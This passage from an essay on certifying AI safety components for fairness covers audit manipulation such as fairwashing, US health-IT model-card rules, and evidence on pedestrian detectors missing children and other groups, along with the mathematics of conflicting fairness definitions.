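Certification gives developers a reason to look for such shortcuts. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. By the time US regulators exposed this in 2015, the cars had been polluting far more than their certified figures for years. A learned component can fail similarly without anyone intending to cheat. If a developer knows that the test images show children standing in daylight and trains the detector on many such images, the detector will score better on the test, but children who run out at dusk may be no safer.

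"Fairwashing" means deliberately making an unfair model look fair. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed how a company could do this when it has to explain an opaque model. The company can publish a simpler model that imitates the original as its explanation, and many simple models may imitate it about equally well. The researchers' program searches these for one that agrees with the original on most decisions but looks fairer by a chosen measure. The auditor sees the fairer-looking rules, while the company goes on using the unfair model. The researchers found such explanations for models that predict income and reoffending.

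Test results can mislead in the same way. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) shows how a company that discloses only a sample of its data as evidence could choose one that appears fair yet resembles the full data so closely that an auditor would struggle to detect the selection. For example, the original braking detector missed 50 of 1,000 children. Its developer could submit 500 of those tests, including only 10 of the misses, and match them to the full set for light, distance and age. The reported miss rate would be 2% instead of 5%, and an assessor who checked whether the sample was representative would find nothing wrong.

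A certifier can prevent this trick by demanding every record or, better, by collecting its own test images and keeping them secret, which would also make it harder for developers to train for known test conditions. Collecting images costs money, especially for small groups, which need large samples. Developers can manipulate physical measurements too, as the Volkswagen case shows, so these findings mainly support independent testing. Fairness is probably more vulnerable to manipulation than most properties, though, because a dishonest developer has more definitions and groupings to choose from.

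### False comfort and political choices

Even an accurate certificate could do harm. A hospital that buys software with a fairness certificate may stop checking how the software treats the hospital's own patients, who may differ from those in the test. A manufacturer could show the certificate to a court, and people with a complaint would have to argue against an official finding as well as the company. Buyers are also likely to remember the certificate longer than the conditions attached to it.

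The other worry is that a certificate settles a political question by technical means. If a standards committee permits a gap of one percentage point between the miss rates for adults and children, it has decided how much extra danger children may face. Most of its members might be engineers from the companies concerned. Once the number is in a standard, engineers will apply it like any other tolerance, and parents or disabled people who object will be too late to influence it.

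This is a good reason for legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, to set the limit, but not for doing without one. Setting only an overall limit, which can hide a high miss rate for children, is also a decision about how much danger they may face, though hardly anyone would notice it had been made.

### The US rules on health software

The United States has tried a mild fairness requirement and is about to end it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for developers of electronic health records, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals reported having certified software in 2021.

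In its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, ONC extended the programme to predictive tools inside these records, such as sepsis alerts. It wanted users to be able to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The National Law Review describes the aim as guardrails that would increase health equity and help people use predictive models in an informed way. Mondaq's *ONC steps into AI regulation by imposing requirements for predictive decision support* reports that from January 2025, developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, more than twice the 14 ONC first proposed. People often call such a list a model card.

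The law firm Hooper Lundy sets out the nine categories of information, three of which mention fairness. Developers had to describe their process for ensuring fairness, including how they reduced bias, and state how often they monitored fairness and when they would reassess it. Another category covered how well the input data represented the population. Developers also had to publish how they analysed and governed the tools' risks and review that account every year, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC required these disclosures but did not set a maximum gap between groups of patients.

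In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. It would keep the criterion on decision support but drop the model cards and the related risk-management duties. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives ONC's two reasons as consistency with the White House's deregulatory policy on AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

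Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed dropping the model cards. Some commenters argued that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside. When ONC introduced the requirement, it similarly expected the information to help organisations "during procurement, implementation, and analysis" (quoted by Hooper Lundy).

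ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) notes in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had scaled back the proposal considerably and removed only 14 criteria. But the rule still dropped the model cards and the risk-management duties, effective 28 December 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers, welcomed several of the changes without mentioning the cards.

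None of these reasons is that fairness is impossible to define or measure. ONC dropped the information about validity and performance along with the information about fairness, so the episode offers little support for the philosophical doubts. It does support the more practical doubt that disclosure has little effect if nobody has to act on it. ONC's evidence about clinicians does not settle that question, because it leaves out the purchasing and safety teams.

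The argument that other authorities should handle fairness resembles EASA's argument from its remit. It has a gap because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. A hospital that wants the information will have to require it in its contracts. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

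### Certificates for a narrow claim

Supporters of certification reply that safety is as contested as fairness, because its definitions leave open whose risk counts and how much is acceptable. Safety also depends on context. A braking system that is safe at 30 kilometres an hour may not be safe at 100. Certifiers deal with this by stating the conditions and agreeing on limits beforehand.

Know-Center recommends the same for fairness. Certifiers should never call an application fair without qualification, only "fair in the following sense", with a clear description of the definition and the context. The developer works out which groups are vulnerable, where customers will use the product, what the law there requires and how fair the situation is without the product. The developer then chooses a definition. The certifier reviews the choice, looks for harms that the developer left out, calculates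 the measures and writes a report that users can understand.

For the braking system, the certifier might state that, in its own tests on urban roads in daylight, a given version missed no more than 2.5% of adults and 2.5% of children. The statement does not need the word "fair". A buyer could see from it that the tests did not cover wheelchair users or driving at night, which reduces the danger of false comfort.

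Know-Center's procedure is weak because the developer chooses the definition of fairness. The scan-reading device in the earlier example had equal error rates for older and younger patients, but its flags were less reliable for the younger ones. The developer could truthfully claim equal error rates, obtain a certificate for them, and omit the difference in reliability. Only the certifier's review would prevent this, and the certifier would then be making the value judgement that certifying a narrow claim was supposed to avoid. A regulator can remove the developer's choice by fixing the measure and the groups for a whole class of products. This is realistic for pedestrian detectors, where missing a person is clearly the most important error, but less realistic for software that helps to set bail.

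### Certifying the process or the product

A certifier could also assess how the developer works instead of how the component performs. It would check whether the developer identified the groups at risk, collected data on them, recorded its trade-offs and followed up complaints. This approach would not need a single definition of fairness, and its findings would remain useful when the developer retrained the model, whereas test results apply only to the version tested. Much of the information ONC required under HTI-1 concerned developers' practices.

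But a careful process can still produce a bad detector. A developer could document every step, discover that its detector misses 5% of children, record the fact and start selling the car. Anisetti and colleagues treat fairness as a property of behaviour that an assessor has to evaluate in context, and suggest that it may apply to the finished model but not to the data or the training process. For components that can injure people, this is a strong reason to test the product against a limit for each group and to refuse approval if it fails, however thorough the documentation.

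The certifier would still need to examine the process for what tests cannot reveal, such as why the developer left out a group or whether it will repeat the tests after an update. Some harms have no accepted measure, including several in the PRAISE tables, such as limits on people's autonomy. For these harms, the certifier may be able to assess only the process, and should certify only that the developer followed it, not that the product is fair.

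## Whether learned safety components fail some groups more often

The four views would matter less in practice if learned components already protected every group about equally well. Researchers have tested this mostly on pedestrian detectors, and the results differ by group. There is strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is weak and has changed over time, and very few tests have included wheelchair users.

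### Skin tone

Much of the concern about skin tone goes back to Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They used BDD100K, a large set of street images from New York and the San Francisco area. They divided the people in the images into a lighter-skinned group (types 1 to 3) and a darker-skinned group (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight. They kept only people who filled at least 10,000 pixels, because even a single annotator labelled smaller images inconsistently. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

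Wilson and colleagues scored eight detectors by average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A detector reports a person by drawing a box around them, and the report counts as correct only if the box overlaps enough with one drawn by a human. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When the required overlap was 75%, the detectors averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When it was 50%, they averaged 92.0% and 91.4%.

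The detectors therefore found both groups almost equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. Some systems use the box to estimate a pedestrian's distance, so a badly placed one can matter, but missing the person is a worse fault. Later work sometimes confuses misplaced boxes with missed people. For example, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 study as evidence of a higher miss rate for darker skin.

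The sample was also small. The researchers estimated that a detector's score could be wrong by up to 17 percentage points for the darker-skinned group and 8 for the lighter-skinned group, so chance could explain even the 11-point gap. They calculated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors showed a gap at the stricter threshold, but all were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their results are not independent. The gap also appeared in the larger set of training images, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

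*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) used a measure closer to safety, the miss rate, to test four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors. Its skin-tone labels came from the 2019 study and covered 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in the BDD100K training images, so the two studies are not independent.

The study's result changed considerably between versions. The first version gave average miss rates of 38.58% for darker-skinned and 31.05% for lighter-skinned pedestrians, a gap of about 7.5 points. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for almost all of this gap. They missed 8% and 11% of lighter-skinned pedestrians, respectively, but each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned ones. The average gap for the other six detectors was about a quarter of a point. In the revised study, finally titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average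 gap for all eight is 0.44 points. The two detectors no longer do badly on darker skin, and in dry weather YOLOX missed 3.5% of darker-skinned and 4.2% of lighter-skinned pedestrians. The identical 38.78% miss rate for two different designs suggests an error in processing the images, although this is only a guess. Whatever the explanation, the revised gap is the one to cite as the study's finding.

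A newer detector, YOLO11, also shows little difference between demographic groups. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested it for bias before using it to find people in a huge collection of web images. The detector found between 82% and 83% of people in each group. The small differences ran in opposite directions in the two test sets, which suggests that they reflect the choice of images more than a consistent weakness. However, these were general photographs, and a detector that does well on them could still perform poorly on a dark street.

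Current evidence gives little reason to expect a large skin-tone gap in daylight detection. The evidence is weaker for night, when low contrast is most likely to matter. The 2019 study had only 15 darker-skinned people in its night-time test images, and its detector scored better on them than on lighter-skinned people.

### Children and women

The result for children barely changed between versions. Li and colleagues had two people label the age and sex of pedestrians in four sets of street images, with a third person settling disagreements. They included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. In the final version, the eight detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, and every detector did worse on children.

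The sample had 591 children and 19,524 adults. With that many children, chance might shift their miss rate by about four percentage points either way, far less than the 20-point gap. To check whether the imbalance between the groups had distorted the comparison, Li and colleagues repeated it with 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the gap remained each time. In the first version, it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set.

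Choosing a better detector doesn't necessarily close the gap between adults and children. Faster R-CNN, one of the best in the study, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. PRNet, the worst, missed about 44% and 61%. The gap in percentage points is similar, but Faster R-CNN was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, while PRNet was 1.4 times as likely. The overall miss rate would not reveal this difference.

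The difference in miss rates between women and men was small on average, at 1.19 percentage points in the final version, but it depended on the light. In the first version, the detectors missed 20% of both women and men by day, and 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men at night. In the revised version, they also missed a larger share of women than men in the dark. Rain raised the miss rates for both children and adults by about 11 points, so the gap between them barely changed. This last result is weak because the miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contained only about 20 children.

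### Wheelchair users

Researchers know much less about wheelchair users because a data set that labels everybody "pedestrian" cannot be used to calculate a separate miss rate for them. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) notes that vulnerable road users are under-represented in most, if not all, popular pedestrian data sets. Li and colleagues left disability out of their study because annotators could not identify it consistently in images from a car's camera.

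*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for a disability rights organisation, describes a researcher who tested a driving model on images of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura calls the evidence anecdotal. The case is a good reason to include unusual ways of moving in tests, but it cannot show how often detectors miss wheelchair users.

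Better data are becoming available. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) published more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, sorted into nine categories such as a person resting with a walker or pushing an empty wheelchair. They knew of no other public data set that showed people with such a range of mobility aids outdoors in real conditions. One earlier data set was filmed inside a hospital, another came from a simulator, and a third was never released.

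Liu and colleagues then trained seven detectors on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The best average precision, over the nine categories and a range of required overlaps, was 49.5%. Mistaking a cane user for someone with a walker lowered a detector's score, though it would make no difference to a braking system, so this figure doesn't mean that the detectors missed half the people. The detectors were also trained on the same kind of images, so their scores cannot show how an ordinary pedestrian detector would perform.

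The scenes differ from real traffic as well. Graduate students acted as users of mobility aids in a university car park, and the camera was on a pole four metres high. Someone in a wheelchair looks different when viewed from the height of a car's windscreen, especially behind parked cars. A certifier cannot tell from these data whether a detector protects wheelchair users as well as it protects other pedestrians, and should not assume that it does.

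### Driving models that decide whether to stop

Pedestrians' safety also depends on whether the vehicle stops after detecting them. Some developers are experimenting with using general-purpose language models, and vision-language models that also accept images, to make driving decisions. These models learn from text and images that people produced, so they may pick up human prejudices. In US studies, Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than White pedestrians for human drivers to let them cross.

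Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested for this in two ways. For language models, they used descriptions of street images in which a pedestrian was about to cross. A vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL, wrote the descriptions, and the researchers kept 3,157 after checking them by hand. They added a detail about the pedestrian, such as age, religion or disability, and asked the models whether the car should stop. Nothing else in the scene changed, so any difference in the answers must have come from the added detail.

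Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes when the description did not mention gender and in 61% when the pedestrian was female. When the pedestrian was "paralysed", it stopped in 10%. Llama 3.1 stopped 95% of the time for "paralysed" pedestrians and at least 99.6% of the time for every other disability category. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, nearly always stopped, though its rate differed by about half a percentage point between some religions.

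To test vision-language models, Yoldas and colleagues started with 23,812 street images. The images had no group labels, so they had each model classify the pedestrian's characteristics and compared those classifications with its decisions. They counted only images for which the model had already answered that the pedestrian intended to cross and that the car needed to stop. In these cases, Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of pedestrians it classified as fair-skinned and none it classified as dark-skinned. Qwen-3-VL chose to stop for 35% of those it classified as women and 28% of those it classified as men.

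The overall stopping rates are more alarming than the gaps between groups. The four vision-language models typically chose to stop in between 1% and 30% of the cases where they had judged stopping necessary. A safety assessor would reject all four before comparing groups, and a difference between 7% and zero is little evidence of how a competent driving model would behave. The models also had only about 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none was part of a working car.

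The text results are better evidence of a real weakness, provided that information about the pedestrian's identity reaches the model. It sometimes would, since Qwen-3-VL's descriptions of the 3,346 images behind these scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although nobody had asked for it. A developer could remove such words before the driving model receives the description, but this would not work for a model that makes its decision directly from the image.

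### Speech recognition and medical images

Gaps also occur in components that deal with people inside a vehicle or in a hospital. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers in the United States. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of words spoken) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

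A cockpit or car system might do better, because radio phrases and spoken commands are more limited than conversation, and speech recognition has improved since 2020. The study still supports testing such systems by accent.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on large public collections of chest X-rays and measured how often it labeled patients with a disease as "no finding." In the largest collection, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Such errors can directly harm patients, who may go untreated.

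The main doubt is whether the labels were accurate, because software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and got some wrong. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the test images came from the same collections as the training images and shared their faults. If doctors had recorded disease less accurately for one group, some of the network's apparent errors might be errors in the records. The disparity would still deserve investigation, but the developer might need to correct the labels before changing the network.

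### Why the cause decides the remedy

A pedestrian detector could perform worse for one group for several reasons, the most familiar being that its training data contain few examples of that group. The BDD100K training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so a model has fewer darker-skinned examples to learn from, and that group counts for less in the average error that training reduces. Wilson and colleagues tested the second effect by giving errors on darker-skinned people three times the usual weight. At the stricter overlap threshold, the score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. Both groups gained, but the gap narrowed by only about one point, so the smaller group's lower weight in the average explains at most a small part of it.

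Small size in the image is a likely reason that detectors miss children more often. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to occupy small areas of the image. But their comparison did not hold size constant, so the scarcity of children in training images may also contribute. A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing miss rates for children and for more distant adults who appear equally tall. If the rates were the same, size would be the main cause.

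Objects that hide part of the body can also produce gaps. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. A hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for parts of the head. The miss rate was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as most people crossing the road are, than for people seen from behind. These effects were in the same direction when the researchers excluded pedestrians less than 110 pixels tall.

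The study did not include labels for age or disability, so it cannot show which groups are most affected. Still, a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide almost all of a small child and much of a wheelchair user's body. In the 2019 study, however, removing partly hidden people from the test did not reduce the skin-tone gap.

Labelling can create a gap between groups even when the detector misses no one. Wilson and colleagues note that the boxes in one data set often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in another generally leave them out. The boxes from a detector trained on the second data set will overlap less with those in the first, and this would look like a difference between groups if one group carried more luggage.

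The cause determines which measures would help, and whether an engineer could request them without naming a group.

| Cause | Possible remedy | Does the remedy require identifying the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Collect more images of the group or give its errors more weight in training | Yes |
| Small size in the image | A camera with higher resolution, or a lower speed | No |
| Hidden parts of the body | Sensors in other positions, or a lower speed beside parked cars | No |
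| Poor light | Better headlights or an infrared camera | No |
| Wrong or inconsistent labels | Correct the labels and repeat the test | Only to check whether the errors are more common for one group |
| A model that reacts to identity | Remove the information, or retrain the model to disregard it | Yes, at least for testing |

A better camera is an ordinary safety measure. It helps everyone, probably children most, so a certifier who holds the narrow view could require it without mentioning fairness. Collecting more images of children, however, is a fairness measure in form, even when its purpose is to prevent injuries, because someone has to decide that children deserve more attention than their numbers on the road would give them. The two kinds of measure overlap when the safety requirements include a per-group limit, which gives the developer a safety reason to collect the images.

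Knowing the cause of the gap does not excuse it. Some women could reduce their risk in a crash by choosing a larger car, but children cannot change their height. If size fully explained why detectors miss children, the manufacturer would know where to look for a solution, but the children would be in just as much danger.

### From a missed detection to an injury

None of these detector studies linked its results to collisions. A miss rate for single images can differ greatly from the rate at which a car fails to brake, because the car receives many images of the same pedestrian. Suppose that a system examines five images in a row and one detection is enough to make it brake. If every miss were independent, the average detector in the final version of Li and colleagues' study would miss a child all five times with probability

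0.4389⁵ ≈ 1.6%

and an adult with probability

0.2375⁵ ≈ 0.08%

The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1.5, but a child would be more than 20 times as likely as an adult to be missed. In practice, misses are correlated, because whatever hides a child in one image usually hides the same child in the next. In the extreme case where the detector misses the same people in all five images, the rates would stay at 44% for children and 24% for adults. To avoid false alarms, many systems also wait for several detections before braking, and this would raise both rates.

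Often the detector does find the pedestrian eventually, and what matters is how soon. In an invented example, a camera shows a person H metres tall at a distance of Z metres with a height in pixels of

h = 1,000 × H / Z

If the detector reliably finds people once they are 50 pixels tall, it finds an adult of 1.75 metres at 35 metres and a child of 1.10 metres at 22 metres. If the car starts braking after half a second and then decelerates at 8 m/s², it stops within 19 metres from 50 km/h and avoids both. From 60 km/h it needs almost 26 metres, so it still stops in time for the adult but hits the child at about 28 km/h. Whether this weakness in the detector leads to a serious collision depends on the car's speed, so an assessor needs to know where and how fast the car will drive.

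Other parts of the vehicle can narrow or widen a gap between groups. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, does not depend on street lighting and may detect a child whom the camera misses in the dark. Radar may receive a weaker signal from a small body. Tests of complete vehicles include these effects but do not always show good protection. In *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*, Kea Wilson (2025) reports on a study that advised against relying on automation alone to detect pedestrians and avoid collisions. The findings concern pedestrians in general, so they do not show whether the night-time weakness affects women or children more.

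A car can also endanger a group even when it detects everyone in it. Yoldas and colleagues point out that pedestrians who wait longer for vehicles to stop may grow impatient and take greater risks when they cross. If a collision followed, investigators might blame the pedestrian and never examine how the vehicle determined when to stop.

Collision records by group would be the most direct evidence, but Waymo's published figures do not separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. Police reports of ordinary crashes also often fail to mention whether a victim was using a wheelchair, according to CityLab's *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* (2015). The article describes a Georgetown University study which found that pedestrians in wheelchairs were about a third more likely than others to die in road accidents.

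These deaths happened in ordinary traffic, so they aren't evidence about learned detectors. But the gap in the police reports matters for any test that compares an automated vehicle with human drivers. If the police don't record wheelchair use, a regulator might not be able to tell whether the vehicle had raised or lowered the risk to wheelchair users.

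## Which definition of fairness applies, and when definitions conflict

The pedestrian studies compared miss rates between groups. An assessor could also compare how often a component raises false alarms for each group, or how often its warnings are correct. For some components, it is mathematically impossible to make all three rates equal across groups. This limit depends on how common the condition being detected is in each group, and it does not apply to every kind of safety component, so it does not justify dropping fairness requirements for all components.

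### Why the three rates conflict

The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, software that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both cannot also have the same false-positive and false-negative rates for both.

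Her argument needs four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of cases in which the condition is really present;
- TPR, the true positive rate: the share of real cases that the component detects, or one minus the miss rate;
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of the other cases in which it raises a false alarm;
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of its warnings that are correct.

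Among N cases, pN are real and the component detects TPR × pN of them. For every correct warning there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false alarms is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N cases without the condition gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so ratings with the same positive predictive value for both groups had to produce some difference in error rates.

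Among components that detect anything, the only exception is one that never raises a false alarm. Its PPV is 1, so both sides of the equation are zero whatever the base rate. It could still miss a tenth of the real cases in each group, but its negative results would then be wrong more often in the group with the higher base rate, and they would be equally reliable as well only if its predictions were perfect.

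### What each choice means for drowsy drivers

Suppose a car's drowsiness monitor detects 90% of drowsy periods in each of two groups of drivers, and half its warnings are correct in each group. The first group, perhaps night-shift workers, is drowsy 10% of the time, and the second is drowsy 2% of the time. By the equation, the monitor gives false alarms in 10% of the periods when drivers in the first group are awake and alert, compared with about 1.8% for the second group.

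These figures are invented, but base rates do differ between groups of drivers. In *Drowsy Driving and Risk Behaviors*, Wheaton, Shults and colleagues (2014) analysed a survey of 92,102 US adults, 4% of whom said they had fallen asleep while driving in the previous 30 days. The share was 5.9% among people aged 18 to 24, 1.8% among those 65 or over, and 9.1% among people who usually slept five hours or less. The survey counted drivers who had dozed off at least once, so it does not show how much of their driving time they spent drowsy.

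The table shows the results for 10,000 periods of driving by each group, depending on which rate the developer makes equal across the groups. The often-drowsy group has 1,000 drowsy periods and the rarely drowsy group has 200.

| What is equal for both groups | Often-drowsy group | Rarely drowsy group |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (90%) and share of warnings that are correct (50%) | 900 detected, 900 false alarms | 180 detected, 180 false alarms |
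| Detection rate (90%) and false alarm rate (10%) | 900 detected, 900 false alarms | 180 detected, 980 false alarms |
| Share of warnings that are correct (50%) and false alarm rate (1.8%) | 165 detected, 165 false alarms | 180 detected, 180 false alarms |
| Share of periods with a warning (3.6%) | At most 360 detected | 180 detected, 180 false alarms |

The first choice protects both groups equally well and makes a warning equally likely to be correct in either group, but night-shift workers get more false alarms. The second removes that difference by giving the other group more false alarms. Only 16% of that group's warnings would be correct, and its drivers might learn to ignore them. A developer could instead reduce the night-shift workers' false-alarm rate to 1.8%, which would be better for everyone but would require a better monitor. The third and fourth choices each satisfy a respectable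 definition of fairness, but they are the most dangerous because they leave most of the night-shift workers' drowsy periods without a warning.

A certifier concerned with crashes should therefore first require good detection for every group. False alarms still matter, because a driver who gets too many may switch the warnings off, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) allows. Under this regulation, a drowsiness warning system can pass if it detects more than 40% of drowsy events on average across at least ten test participants, or if the lower confidence bound on its detection rate is above 20%. The Commission prefers the second test because it expects systems that pass it to work equally well for all drivers. The regulation also requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but neither test limits false alarms, so a system that warned every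 driver constantly would meet both thresholds.

The equation does not justify every gap in false alarms. Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* reports that, because its owner had small eyes, a car from the Chinese maker Xpeng kept warning him that he was distracted or asleep, and that a car commentator had the same trouble with several other brands. In MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued*, the driver of a Xiaomi car describes getting more than 20 alerts on some trips, while his sister gets none in the same car. Nobody has suggested that people with small eyes are drowsy more often. If the base rates are equal, all the other rates in the equation can be equal too, and the extra false alarms are a defect.

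### Calibrated scores

Many components compute a score before they decide whether to warn. If the score is calibrated within each group, 0.2 means a 20% chance of drowsiness in either group. The score is balanced if people who are drowsy have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who are not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can also be balanced only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

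*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives a short explanation. The average of a calibrated score over a whole group equals the group's base rate. If x is the average score of alert periods and y that of drowsy periods, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or

y = 1 − x × (1 − p)/p

For the often-drowsy group this is the line y = 1 − 9x, and for the other group it is y = 1 − 49x, where x is the average score in alert periods and y is the average score in drowsy periods. The lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If alert periods averaged 0.02 in both groups, drowsy periods would average 0.82 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, where the score would be useless because it would be no higher in drowsy periods than in alert ones.

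An assessor also cannot infer from a calibrated score that warnings are equally reliable across groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that applying a single warning threshold generally loses calibration, even when the original score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that the monitor warns at any score above 0.4. If most of one group's warnings come from scores near 0.9 and most of the other's from scores near 0.5, about 90% of warnings will be correct in the first group and 50% in the second. The paper offers a method for adjusting decisions to restore equal reliability, but it requires each person's group membership, which a carmaker may not have or may not be allowed to use.

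### Why pedestrian detectors escape the conflict

The equation requires a false positive rate for each group, which *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) defines over the negative cases that belong to that group. This is easy for the drowsiness monitor, because every period of alertness belongs to a driver. But if a braking system reacts to a shadow on an empty road, the false positive can't be assigned to either adults or children.

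The test also has no useful base rate. Every child and adult in it is a person the detector should find, so p is 1 for both groups and p/(1 − p) would mean dividing by zero. The miss rate is the only error rate that an assessor can compare between groups. Studies of pedestrian detectors compare miss rates, as the review in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shows. One of the earlier studies it describes found that older kinds of detector also missed children more often, and women slightly more often.

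The impossibility results are therefore not an argument against limiting the share of children that a detector may miss. A better camera could in principle close the gap in detection rates between children and adults, but it could not remove the mathematical conflict between fairness definitions in the drowsiness monitor.

The conflict returns when a system predicts something about the people it has detected, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Children may step out more often than adults. Each wrong prediction concerns a particular child or adult, so an assessor can calculate a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each group. If the groups' base rates differ, the assessor cannot require every fairness measure to be equal across them. One car can contain both detection and prediction components, so its safety case may need different fairness requirements for each.

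### Matching the definition to the component

For components that detect people, such as pedestrian detectors, the relevant definition is equal opportunity, which compares miss rates across groups. A limit on each group's miss rate uses the same measurement.

For components that classify people, the choice of definition depends on which error injures someone and what happens after a warning. A missed tumour can kill, so software that reads scans should first have to detect disease well in every group. False alarms can lead to unnecessary biopsies, so they need a limit as well. The reliability of a flag matters most when a doctor acts on it. In the earlier example, the scan-reading device's flags were less reliable for younger patients, and its manufacturer cannot make them equally reliable without making the error rates unequal. Requiring the manufacturer to tell doctors about the difference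 is more sensible than requiring equal reliability.

Demographic parity, which requires positive reports at the same rate in every group, rarely suits either type. Every person in a detection test is a real case, so demographic parity there is the same as equal opportunity. If it were applied to driving time, a car would have to brake for children as often as for adults, no matter how few children were on the road.

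Demographic parity would force a drowsiness monitor to make errors if drivers in one group are drowsy more often than those in the other. If the monitor gives warnings in a share r of a group's driving periods and the driver is drowsy in a share p, it must be wrong in a share of periods at least as large as the difference between r and p. If r is the same for both groups and p is 10% in one and 2% in the other, the two error rates add up to at least 8%, however good the technology is. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites the general result that, with unequal base rates, any classifier with demographic parity must make large errors in at least one group. Demographic parity does not guarantee useful warnings either, because a developer could meet it by warning one group when its members are drowsy and the other at random. *Classification*,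 a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, makes a similar point about an employer that selects carefully from one group and carelessly from another.

Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Kleinberg and colleagues say it is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment.

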